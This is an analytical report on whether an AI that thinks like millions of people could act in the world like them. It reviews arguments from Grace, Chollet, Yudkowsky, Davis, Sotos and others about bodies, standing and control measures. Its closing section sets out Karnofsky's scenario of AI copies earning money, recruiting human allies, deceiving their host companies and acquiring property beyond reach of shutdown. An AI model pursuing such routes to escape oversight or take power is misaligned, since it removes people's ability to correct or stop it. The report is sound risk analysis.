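# Whether a superintelligence equal to many human minds could act in the physical world as that many people

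## What it means for one AI to equal many people

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. There is no agreed unit for measuring one, so writers on AI tend to compare it to a number of people, such as a thousand researchers, a million, or the population of a whole country. But a million people do more than think. They carry boxes, sign leases, give evidence in court, notice what has changed on their street, and vote. An AI could match all their thinking and still do none of these things, or it could achieve the same results in other ways. Researchers disagree about which is more likely.

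In this report, an agent's reach means what it can cause to happen in the world, in how many places, and how fast. A channel is any route from an AI's output to an effect in the world, such as a robot, a person, a payment or a computer system.

### Bostrom's forms of superintelligence

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes three ways for a mind to exceed ours. A speed superintelligence, according to Katja Grace's chapter guide, *Superintelligence 5* (2014), does what a person does, only faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people do work that other animals cannot. The EA Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence*, using Bostrom's definition, describes a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects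 that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Corporations come closest among existing things, but AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* points out that Bostrom reserves the term for something much more powerful.

The collective form is the natural one to compare with a population, but it has limits that the speed form lacks. Adding minds helps only when a task splits into parts that can be done in parallel, and the minds working on those parts then have to communicate. In Grace's example, a person sped up tenfold finds a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching at once find it only a little faster than one.

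Bostrom also uses the word "reach", in a different sense. Each form of superintelligence has its own "direct reach", meaning the tasks it suits best, but all have the same "indirect reach" because any of them could eventually build the others. This argument is about which minds can produce which others, and does not cover how any of them would obtain things such as a warehouse or a passport.

A more recent definition, in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It should also need no more than about a tenth of the time. A single superintelligence may be a collective of millions of running instances. It must outperform the experts on "virtually all tasks and domains of human activity".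 This requirement is most naturally read as a measure of thinking, because the report puts robotics, law and the AI's interfaces with the world outside its scope, while granting that these will matter greatly. If the phrase also covered physical work such as plumbing and midwifery, the definition alone would settle the question of physical reach. The report adds that such a system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

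### Three ways to count minds

"Equal to a million minds" can mean that a system produces as much thought as a million people, runs as a million copies (a copy is one running instance of a model), or decides as well as a million people would together. A system can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others.

The first way to compare an AI with people is by output. In October 2025, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated how many people's thinking OpenAI's computers could match on tasks that AI could already do. If a company's models process *T* tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one) and a person's working day is equivalent to *h* tokens, the company has the equivalent of *T*/*h* workers. Epoch AI put *T* at about 19 trillion. *h* is harder to estimate, as the two token-based rows below show. The last row uses raw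 computing power instead of tokens.

| What stands for a person's day of thinking | Amount per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed, 380 words a minute for eight hours | 240,000 tokens | about 80 million |
| What the model GPT-5 used on software tasks that take a person an hour, times eight | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| The computing power of a human brain, at 10¹⁵ operations a second | about 10²⁰ operations | about 100,000 |

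The highest figure for the same company in the same month is about 800 times the lowest. Epoch AI combined the two token methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The models and hardware have changed since then, but nobody has found a unit that gives more consistent estimates.

Counting copies seems more solid, but it leaves out how fast each copy thinks. An Epoch AI report from October 2026, listed under *Economic impact of AI*, estimates that the memory shipped in AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models. (An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or an email account.) AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million copies by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Multiplying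 copies by speed gives the equivalent of about 50 million human minds. *Counting AGIs* quotes a similar vision from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with millions of instances, each running at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Decision quality is the hardest to measure and probably matters most. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office. None met its standard for an employee, according to *Our latest work*. Running more copies of a model would not obviously fix this, because systems built on the same model can make the same mistakes together, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, whereas people tend to make different mistakes.

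How minds are organised might matter more than how many there are. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that intelligence has always been social, and that agents can now split into copies, give each copy part of a problem and recombine the results. Petter Holme objects in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that groups can be stupid too, and that the diminishing returns of academic science suggest collective intelligence does not simply scale. His reply is a short blog post without measurements, and he concedes that nobody yet knows which view is right. In the discussion under Grace's guide, one reader reports that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew about as much. Another reader, who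 does graphene experiments, replies that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first reader's data are not available to check, but both explanations would mean that adding scientists did not increase advances proportionally.

### What people have and copies lack, and the reverse

An AI that passed all of these tests would equal a million people in output, number of copies and judgement, but it would still differ from them in most other respects.

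A million people have a million bodies, each in a different place. Each person knows things that nobody has written down, such as which road floods, which supplier pays late and who in the office makes the decisions. They have relatives and old colleagues who will do them favours without asking why. They also have standing, meaning the rights, accounts, property, jobs and offices that make a person's acts count with other people and with institutions. They can own a house, sue, hold a licence and vote. Much of this comes with being a person and hardly depends on how well that person thinks. A careless voter's ballot, for example, counts as much as a political scientist's. Starting a second copy of a model adds no bodies or votes, whereas doubling a population doubles both.

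Copies have advantages of their own, and they are large. Genewein and colleagues list those that grow with computing power:

- A model can take in several books in seconds.
- More computing power speeds up its thinking, or widens it by running more lines of thought in parallel.
- It can hold far more in working memory than a person.
- It can move from one computer to another.
- Operators can copy it together with everything it has learned, then pause it and restart it when they need it.
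- Copies can share what they learn almost directly, where people have to explain it to each other.

Many copies can also hold many conversations at once, all drawing on the same knowledge. Bostrom adds that duplicates could have well-aligned goals. A million people spend much of their effort persuading, supervising and paying one another, and a million copies might avoid a lot of that work.

The two lists overlap little, since nearly all the items on the copies' side concern thinking and communication, while those on the people's side nearly all concern place and recognition by others. When Genewein and colleagues describe how fast an AI could interact with the world, they add the condition that someone has connected it to suitable sensors and actuators (the motors and other parts that move things).

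### Ten thousand agents and a proof

A real case already shows this gap. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down under them. The proof shows that it can, with a fluid that starts at rest and reaches unbounded speed in finite time under a smooth outside force.

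A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they sent 2.7 million messages and produced around 130 billion tokens. At Epoch AI's most generous rate, which counts one model token as one token of human thought, that output equals about 2,200 years of work for one person working 250 days a year. At the rates from software tasks, it equals between 65 and 650 years. These conversions are rough and come from an older model, but even the low end is longer than a full career. Judged by its result, the group did what the whole field had not managed since the 1930s. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

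This research community had almost no physical presence. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, but OpenAI monitored and isolated them, so they couldn't telephone a colleague or order equipment. OpenAI's staff did the rest. They heard a rumour that others had solved such problems, chose which ones to try, and gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes question to different groups of agents. When about 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations (the same equations without viscosity) in roughly 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from the other problems. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to gather the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

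Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, and a bitter dispute over credit followed. Live Science describes a tense meeting, offers of authorship, a public statement and a news conference. This part of science depends on relationships, and humans handled all of it without the agents whose proof was at stake.

This case shows that thinking on this scale can happen with almost no ability to act in the world, but not that this limit is unavoidable. OpenAI chose to isolate the agents, and the same agents would have been able to do more with live email and a budget. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to isolated work because a computer can check a proof without a physical experiment, whereas ten thousand chemists would have needed laboratories.

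### Two meanings of "no body"

People sometimes say that AI cannot do what people do because it has no body. They may mean that it cannot think as people do or that it cannot act as people do, and these two claims need different evidence.

Whether an AI could equal many people in thinking depends partly on whether intelligence needs a body, which cognitive scientists have long debated. Supporters of embodied cognition hold that a mind must live in and interact with the physical world before its symbols can mean anything. Ma and Narayanan (2026) disagree in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no contact with the world. The other abilities need grounding, which ties symbols to something outside them, but they argue that a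 digital environment with consistent rules can provide it. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on their definition of intelligence. They also expect that AI will probably become intelligent through embodiment first, because a rich enough digital world is hard to build.

The debate over whether a bodiless system can think as well as anyone matters little for its reach, because even a system that could would still need some way to act. Ma and Narayanan describe one. They imagine an agent on the internet with the goal of earning money. It sells code fixes and small software tools, compares what each line of work earns, and expands the best. At certain points it needs a "cooperative human" to transfer money, prove an identity online and pass the checks that websites use to keep bots out. Ma and Narayanan treat this person as a detail of the set-up, since all the ideas must come from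 the agent. But the helper provides a legal identity and an account, which the agent's intelligence does not. Because there is only one helper, an agent that thought like a million people would have the standing of a single person in this arrangement.

Embodiment, in the sense that matters for reach, is therefore the ability to act through a body or machines that sense and move things. Sienicki and Sienicki treat it as one of several channels of influence, alongside software, communication networks, organisations and people.

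### From thinking to effective power

The same two authors offer a compact way to lay out what else an AI needs. They write its effective power as

*P* = *F*(**c**, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*)

where **c** stands for the relevant cognitive capabilities and *a* for autonomy, meaning how far the system can act without step-by-step supervision. The letter *r* is access to resources such as money, data, computers and help from people. Delegated authority, *d*, is power to decide or act that a person or organisation has given the system and can in principle take back. Coordination, *k*, covers its links with other systems and institutions, and *η* is everything around it, including laws and safety controls.

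This is a list of factors written as a formula. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that they have not measured anything on a common scale, do not specify the function *F*, and do not assume that every factor must be present or that more of one always means more power. Nobody could therefore use the formula to calculate the reach of an AI equal to a million minds.

It is still useful as a checklist. The Navier–Stokes agents were very capable and coordinated closely within their group. They had plenty of computing power but few other resources, almost no authority over anything outside the problem, and an environment designed to contain them. Calling a system "equal to a million minds" specifies **c** and perhaps part of *k*, but none of the other entries.

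Much of the disagreement is about the shape of *F*, which the paper leaves open. If every factor is necessary, a huge surplus of thinking cannot make up for having no authority. If the factors can substitute for one another, an AI that does enough thinking can find a way to earn the money, win the trust or design the machine it needs. Each is probably true of some tasks.

### Three claims about reach

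Arguments about superintelligence often run together three claims that need separate support.

The boldest claim is that an AI equal to a million minds can, by its nature, affect the world as much as a million people from the start. The Navier–Stokes agents are strong evidence against this. They could do the thinking, but they could affect almost nothing outside their computers until people published the result. The claim holds only for tasks that consist entirely of thinking.

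A more careful claim is that such an AI could gain an ability to act in the physical world that it lacks at first. It might earn money, recruit people, gain access to computer systems or direct the building of machines. Its success would depend on how far thinking can substitute for the other factors, and on how strongly other people and institutions resist. This would also take time, so what the AI can do after a year may be very different from what it can do on its first day.

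Alternatively, people may give the AI the ability to act in the physical world. Companies and governments could connect it to their accounts, factories and offices because it is useful to them, without the AI seeking this access. The relevant evidence is then more about human incentives and habits than about the AI's abilities. For example, someone could doubt that an AI would ever persuade people to let it run a port, and still expect the port's owners to put it in charge.

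Sienicki and Sienicki allow for both of these later routes, noting that operators may widen a system's role and that some deployments may let a system obtain more resources for itself. The routes can merge in practice, since an AI that persuades a manager to extend its access has both acquired that access and been given it. Whether the manager could still withdraw the access a year later may depend on how much of the organisation's work has come to rely on it.

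## The case that many minds are not many people

The boldest of these claims, that an AI equal to a million minds has the reach of a million people from the start, fails even without evidence about any particular group of agents. The argument against it has three steps:

1. What people can bring about depends on their thinking together with their bodies, the places they are in, their relationships and their standing.
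2. An AI that equals a million people in thinking reproduces their thinking and nothing else on that list.
3. Such an AI therefore does not have the reach of a million people merely because it thinks as well as they do.

The argument is valid. Suppose what a person can do depends on their thinking and on everything else about them and their situation. Two agents with the same thinking are guaranteed to be able to do the same things only if everything else is also the same or makes no difference. It plainly does make a difference, since a surgeon in a prison cell can do far less with the same knowledge than she could in an operating theatre.

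Not much follows from this, though. The advantages of being copies might give the AI more reach than a million people. It might also start with very little and acquire the rest, just as an immigrant who arrives without money, papers or acquaintances has almost no *s* but may own a business ten years later. The conclusion that such an AI could never overpower people requires a further premise, that it cannot obtain the missing parts by thinking and that nobody will give them to it. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that a large enough population of AIs could defeat humanity, rejects that premise.

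The second step is also an idealisation, because a running model never starts with nothing. It already has computers, electricity and an owner with a bank account. The important question is how much of these resources it can use for its own purposes.

### Where human power comes from

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the fullest defence of the idea that human power depends on more than thinking. It lists many gaps in the usual argument that AI threatens human survival (an existential risk, or "x-risk"). According to that argument, people dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so a machine more intelligent than a person would come to dominate people. Grace thinks this explanation of human power is wrong.

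She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Intelligence produced much of what Bob enjoys, but almost all of that intelligence was other people's. Bob also has far better means of cooperating, such as instant messaging and banks, whereas the most coordination Alice sees might be an occasional meeting of several tribes.

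So an AI that is only as smart as a person should do little better than Alice, unless it also has what Bob has. Part of that is knowledge, which an AI is well placed to get because it can read the internet. But some knowledge isn't online. People pick up habits by living among others, and a factory is built on design work that even its owner may not have in writing. The rest of what Bob has depends on other people. A person's power varies enormously with whether others employ, pay or listen to them, and with whether they are a citizen or the president. Grace calls these affordances, meaning what an agent's surroundings, including society, allow it to do. People may choose not to grant an AI many of them.

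François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, had reached a similar view in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. (An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI repeatedly designs better AI.) Chollet holds that intelligence is "situational", one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He says a smart human who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". He also expects that a superhuman brain in a human body in the modern world would achieve no more than a smart person does today.

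Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. His stock reply is that chimpanzees also depend on their bodies, surroundings and companions, and this did not stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzees never built a rocket, but nobody could have inferred from this that no human would walk on the Moon.

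That is a good reply to anyone who thinks that dependence on surroundings sets a low ceiling, but it works less well against Grace. The Moon landing took a space agency, many suppliers and several centuries of physics, and Alice, though a genius, could not have begun it. In Yudkowsky's favor, human brains made it possible to build a society that could do this, and chimpanzee brains did not. But people had those brains for tens of thousands of years before they had rockets, which supports Grace.

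Yudkowsky thinks an AI could go through that long build-up quickly and by itself. He argues that civilisation had no outside teacher either, so it must have taught itself by a kind of self-play, as a program improves by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and used self-play to go far beyond all human knowledge of the board game Go in three days. The comparison is flawed because a Go program can play any number of games inside a computer, where the rules are complete, while much of what Bob inherited came from trials on real crops, metals and patients. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, leave open whether people, who increasingly lose games to AI, will also lose out if AI becomes as adept at navigating the real world.

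### Learning to use a new body

Chollet also has a more radical objection, which would apply even to an AI connected to machines. He denies that general intelligence exists. He argues that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus and a human's in being human, and he doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He cites in support the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method can beat chance across all possible problems.

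Yudkowsky replies that "all possible problems" mostly means problems with no pattern to them, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with a rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias, Laplace's rule of succession. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, then after *h* heads and *k* tails the chance of heads on the next toss is

(*h* + 1) / (*h* + *k* + 2)

Before any toss, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about two thirds. A rule that always answers 0.73 does best if the coin's bias is 0.73, but Laplace's rule catches up after a couple of hundred tosses, and it is more general in that it can also learn any other bias. A person is more general still, because a person also notices patterns such as alternating heads and tails, which Laplace's rule misses. None of these methods would be useful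 in a world without patterns, but our world has them.

For an AI with unfamiliar machines to control, this changes the question from whether it could learn to control them to how much experience it would need. Both writers accept that it would need some. Chollet gives no reason to think it would need decades, and Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might learn to use an octopus body in three days. He seems clearly right that this is possible, since people already learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which evolution never prepared them for. But the AI would need a body to practise on, and an AI that equals a million people only in thinking doesn't have one.

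### How much power extra intelligence brings

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disputes the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom had pointed out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity brought humans a spectacular gain in physical power. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) answers that the much larger increase before humans appeared brought no such gain. He reads Bostrom as expecting a superintelligence to stand to people as people stand to mice, and asks what happens if the relation is more like that of an elephant to a mouse. The elephant has a far bigger brain but does not govern the mouse. Davis is also sceptical that one machine could "easily resist and outsmart the united efforts of eight billion people". He gives little weight to extra speed, because a slower machine can do everything that one ten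 times as fast can do if people are willing to wait.

Grace makes the same point with elephants and gnats, and adds some evidence about people. She cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected representatives are smarter than average, but not by much. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force. Chollet likewise argues that if intelligence gave people control over their circumstances, those with exceptional IQs would have far more control than they do.

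An obvious objection to this evidence is that people are all nearly alike. Yudkowsky compares them to cars of the same make and model with slightly different ornaments. Nobody has met a person whose brain was a hundred times larger than normal or ten thousand times faster, so the careers of clever people cannot show the limits of what such a mind would do. Grace anticipates this objection and responds with chess ratings. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, while an amateur and someone making random moves are perhaps 400 to 2,800 points apart. By these figures, which she treats as rough, the differences between people are large compared with the range of ability below them. But chess ratings are a doubtful guide here because they depend so heavily on practice.

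In MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, Rob Bensinger replies to Davis that Bostrom never claimed an AI would be omnipotent. People have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power has obvious limits, and an AI would need only an advantage of that kind. Bensinger also disputes that speed merely saves time, or at least that "merely" is the right word. According to Bostrom, a speedup of at least a million times over the human brain is physically possible, which is a far larger gap than the one between an elephant and a mouse. At that rate, a small community of AI scientists would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, 2,700 years in a day and 250,000 years in three months.

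Bensinger illustrates the advantage of such a lead by imagining someone sent a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technologies they wanted. That person could plausibly become dominant in wealth and power. But the traveller has equipment and a body, which the AI lacks. A traveller who took only the knowledge would have to persuade others, such as a blacksmith, to make the equipment. Bensinger partly concedes this in a note, which says that if a discovery first requires a massive particle accelerator, the resources to build it may matter more than the AI's speed of thought, and people would find it easier to monitor the project.

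Yudkowsky has roughly estimated this loss by imagining AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster inside a virtual world, where they have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI progress might then go 50 times as fast, which would waste about 95% of the extra speed. The loss could well be larger in fields that depend more on crops or patients and less on computers. A fiftyfold gain would still be enormous, and he adds that smart agents look for ways around whatever is holding them up and often succeed.

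Part of this disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Bensinger uses the word for a kind of power that does not depend on physical strength or the details of an agent's environment. By this definition, more intelligence always means more power, and the elephant does not count as very intelligent. But estimates that equate an AI with millions of people are based on tokens, copies and speed, so anyone who relies on them still has to show that the thinking would give the AI power.

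Davis also objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity. A 2026 paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, similarly argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that excellent results on one kind of task do not justify assumptions about others. If so, an AI could equal a million mathematicians but only a few hundred negotiators. Bensinger agrees that AIs' abilities will be uneven, but expects the unevenness to favour useful skills, so that an AI improving itself would prioritise electrical engineering over impressionist painting.

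Grace distinguishes two theories that are easy to confuse. The first is that whoever has more control today will tend to have an even larger share of it tomorrow. The second is that whoever is more intelligent today will have the larger share tomorrow, even if someone else has more of everything else. Warnings about superintelligence depend on the second theory, and she knows of no good reason to believe it. The examples on either side don't really test it, because elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything, clever people are not clever enough by the standard in dispute, and the million-times-faster scientists are hypothetical.

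### An AI the size of a society

Most of Grace's argument concerns an AI somewhat smarter than one person. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of the mathematician John von Neumann did not let them finish almost immediately. Grace says that anyone who expects an AI slightly smarter than a person to make better weapons than such a workforce is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

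An AI equal to a hundred thousand people would, in theory, remove that factor. Grace accepts this, and does not rule out great progress by a set of AI systems that together are more capable than a large number of people. She allows that a "society-scale entity" might achieve what societies achieve. She thinks AIs that add up to slightly more than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but AIs as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. She also guesses that AIs would be better than people at coordinating and at drawing on recorded knowledge. So her best-known comparisons, Alice and the Manhattan Project, give little reassurance about an AI equal to a million minds.

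That concession is somewhat ambiguous, however, because "as capable as a society" could refer to thinking or to acting. The Manhattan Project's workers had to put up buildings and run uranium plants as well as do physics. A hundred thousand minds in a data centre could have done the physics, but they would have needed someone else to do the physical work.

Grace also notes an exception that favours the AI. Suppose several people can solve maths problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10. Society can't solve a 10 either, so the first AI to do it has overtaken all of society while barely surpassing the best individual. In fields that depend on a few exceptional people, an AI would not need to be nearly as large as a society to outperform one.

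The part of her case about money and permission still holds for a very large AI. Most people gain influence by selling their work and buying a share of what everyone else produces. Someone twice as clever gets a larger share of the same technology, not technology that is twice as good. Companies would sell an AI's work in the same way, but an AI presumably needs no wages to motivate it, so the proceeds would go to its owners. The AI would gain only where it could also use the work for its own aims, such as by writing advertisements that advance them a little. If that is right, an AI that did the work of a million people could make its owners immensely powerful while having no money of its own.

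Employers also have a reason to keep a superintelligence out of sensitive jobs. Nobody understands AI systems well enough to be sure how they will behave, and Grace points out that this makes even a perfectly behaved system hard to rely on, because its employer can't confirm that it will behave well. Employers might also have less need to trust an independent AI agent if people with good AI tools could get similar results, especially on large one-off tasks where the delay of using a tool hardly matters.

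These considerations apply however many minds the AI equals. If the wage is zero, a thousand copies earn no more than one, and adding copies doesn't make the system more trustworthy. But these considerations depend on people's choices, including the law on what an AI may own, and people can choose differently. Grace imagines a world where AIs have no property or votes and face suspicion almost everywhere. They are also very persuasive, and nobody can stop them from talking, so she sees a constant risk that people will willingly hand them power.

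### Corporations have hands

Grace tests the usual argument for AI risk by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from humanity's, and large corporations do things far beyond any individual. The same reasoning implies that they will take control of the future, yet hardly anyone thinks they will wipe out humanity. Perhaps this is because they consist of people, who can restrain them, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. In that case, she says, the argument about AI should mention those reasons.

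Nate Soares, also of MIRI, chose lack of intelligence, replying in one line that humans can't stack into superintelligent corporations. Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet offers some evidence for this from a game called Kasparov versus the World. Thousands of chess players, led by four chess masters, worked together in an online forum against Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, and lost. Yudkowsky blames human speech, which he says is too slow and narrow to join many brains into one. Copies of an AI that shared what they knew directly might do much better. But chess suits a single mind because, as in Grace's maths problem, one excellent move beats any number of fairly good ones. The same crowd would easily have brought in a harvest faster than Kasparov.

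Reach depends more on bodies than on brains. A company with a hundred thousand employees is a collective mind of sorts, but it also has a hundred thousand bodies. Its employees can drive vans, sign for parcels and appear in court. The company also owns property and has customers who have dealt with it for years. In the terms used above, it has the *s* as well as the *t*.

A corporation's employees also hold it back. They can refuse an order, work slowly, resign or call a journalist, and a plan that needs thousands of willing participants is hard to keep secret. An AI in a data centre has no employees to carry out its plans or object to them, which makes Grace's comparison less useful than it first appears. Even if corporations behaved well for a century, we could infer little from that about how much an AI could do without people to act for it, or what it would do with machines that never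 refuse.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues that Grace chose the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company, and the greatest risks should come from the most powerful organisations. This objection is fair, but it also fits the view that power depends on more than thinking, because governments are not obviously cleverer than the largest companies but have armies, police and the right to make laws.

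### One actor or fifty thousand

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, John Sotos (2021), a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, models catastrophic risk by separating thinking from acting. He calls whatever does the thinking a central system, and whatever it uses to alter the world a peripheral system. Peripheral systems include weapons, laboratories and even words, since a pamphlet can help to start a revolution. A central system with no peripheral systems can harm nobody, like a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but almost completely paralysed. A mediocre central system can still do terrible harm if it has a strong peripheral system. Stalin was not a superintelligence, but he could kill a million people in 1937 and 1938 because he commanded the Soviet security apparatus, and Sotos says he could not have done so in Switzerland.

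When a superintelligence first appears, the only peripheral systems it can use are those that already exist, and people control them. Sotos therefore treats it as one new member of an existing group, those who are able to end civilisation (he mainly has molecular biologists in mind). Suppose the group has *N* members who act independently, and each has the same chance *P* of ending civilisation in any given year. The chance that civilisation survives one year is (1 − *P*)ᴺ, and the chance that it survives *y* years is that number raised to the power *y*. Setting the result equal to one half and solving for *y* gives the median lifetime of civilisation:

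*y* = ln 0.5 / (*N* ln(1 − *P*)) ≈ 0.693 / (*NP*)

With *N* = 3,000 and *P* equal to one in a million, the median is 231 years, and one more member shortens it by about 0.693 / (*N*(*N* + 1)*P*) years, or 28 days. With 30,000 members, the median is 23 years and one more shortens it by less than seven hours. The reduction from adding one more person who can end civilisation falls roughly with the square of the number who already can.

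A superintelligence might be much more dangerous than a biologist, and the model can allow for that. As long as nobody's yearly chance is above about 0.1, an actor with *k* times the usual chance counts as *k* ordinary actors. In a 2008 survey, researchers who study existential risk put the chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100 at 5%. To be generous, Sotos raises this to 5% a year. That is 50,000 times one in a million, so the superintelligence now counts as 50,000 people. His formula gives these results:

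| The superintelligence counts as | Total number of actors | Median lifetime of civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it does not exist) | 3,000 | 231 years |
| 1 actor | 3,001 | 231 years, less 28 days |
| 100 actors | 3,100 | about 224 years |
| 50,000 actors | 53,000 | about 13 years |

Sotos calls the hundredfold case "hardly a newsworthy event", but that description is hard to apply to the last row, where a single arrival takes away more than two centuries. He answers that 50,000 people able to end civilisation are both likelier and closer than a murderous superintelligence, so governments should deal with the people first. He may be right about priorities. But an AI as dangerous as 50,000 such people would still matter, and it would seem a small addition only because the existing danger was already so great.

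The formula does not determine which row is correct. The figure of 50,000 comes from a deliberately high guess about how likely a superintelligence is to destroy civilisation, not from the number of minds it equals. *P* can be split into the chance that an actor makes an attempt in a given year and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Sotos counts only biologists who know how to end civilisation, so everyone in his group already has some chance of success. A million copies in a sealed data centre would have almost none, so they would add almost nothing to the total. Connecting them to a laboratory would raise their chance of success without changing the number of minds.

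The model also requires its actors to be independent, and copies of one AI may not be. If a million copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt in any year, and they decide independently, at least one will try in about 63% of years. If they always decide alike, the chance of an attempt in a given year is one in a million, but all million copies would take part. *N* is a million in the first case and one in the second, so describing a superintelligence as "equal to a million minds" does not determine *N*.

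Sotos argues that, however many human minds it equals, a superintelligence with a perfect plan may still need things that do not exist yet, such as radio transmitters every thousand feet across the world, and people can interfere while it waits. He wants governments to restrict dangerous peripheral systems in advance, so that a superintelligence with Stalin's ambitions would have little power to act on them, much as Stalin would have had in Switzerland. Davis had earlier given similar advice, recommending that power grids and nuclear weapons be left to conventional programs that engineers understand very well, and that every AI have an off switch it cannot reach.

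Both proposals assume that people will keep the thinking and the machinery apart, and that a superintelligence could not devise machinery of its own. Soares doubts the second assumption. He cites ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in living cells, as evidence that some great powers are out of reach only because people don't understand enough. Sotos also allows that a superintelligence might devise its own machinery. His chart of threats to civilisation has one entry that arrives only with a superintelligence, "New Inventions", and he does not estimate how large that danger is.

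## The case that enough minds can obtain the reach they lack

Keeping an AI away from machinery, as Davis and Sotos recommend, works only if the AI cannot obtain machinery for itself. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that a large enough population of AIs could. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog, Cold Takes, he sets aside why AIs would want to overpower people. He supposes that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that cooperate against them, and then considers who would win.

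Earlier writers had mostly imagined an AI far cleverer than anyone alive. Karnofsky's AIs are only about as able as people. They have no bodies, but each can do anything that a person working remotely from a computer could do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The first such AI will cost far more to train than to run, so whoever trained it will have enough computers to run several hundred million copies.
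2. The copies can earn money and do research. The money buys more computers and the research makes better use of them, so the population grows, perhaps into the billions.
3. With money and human allies, the copies can acquire property where nobody is able to switch them off.
4. From there they can build up equipment until they are stronger than everyone else combined.

The third step is needed because people could unplug the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find a way around it, by having allies own property on their behalf or by deceiving the companies whose computers they run on. He calls this part "necessarily speculative" and offers it as an illustration.

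### How many copies could run

Karnofsky's inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power an AI able to transform the economy would need. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used in training could therefore run a single copy for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

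which is the same as 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

The figure measures an amount of work, so the number of copies running at once depends on how long training took. If training took 100 days, as *Counting AGIs* assumes, the same chips could run almost 1.2 billion copies at once for another 100 days.

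These inputs date from 2022, and Karnofsky had some freedom in choosing them. His running cost is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his training figure is ten times what she expected anyone to have available in 2036. Using her central value for either one would cut the result to 30 million, and using both would cut it to 3 million. Karnofsky points out that her central assumptions about when such an AI arrives would raise the number, because a later AI would have a larger training run. Newer data support his training figure, since *Counting AGIs* extrapolates from them to a largest possible run of 2.6 × 10³⁰ operations in 2036.

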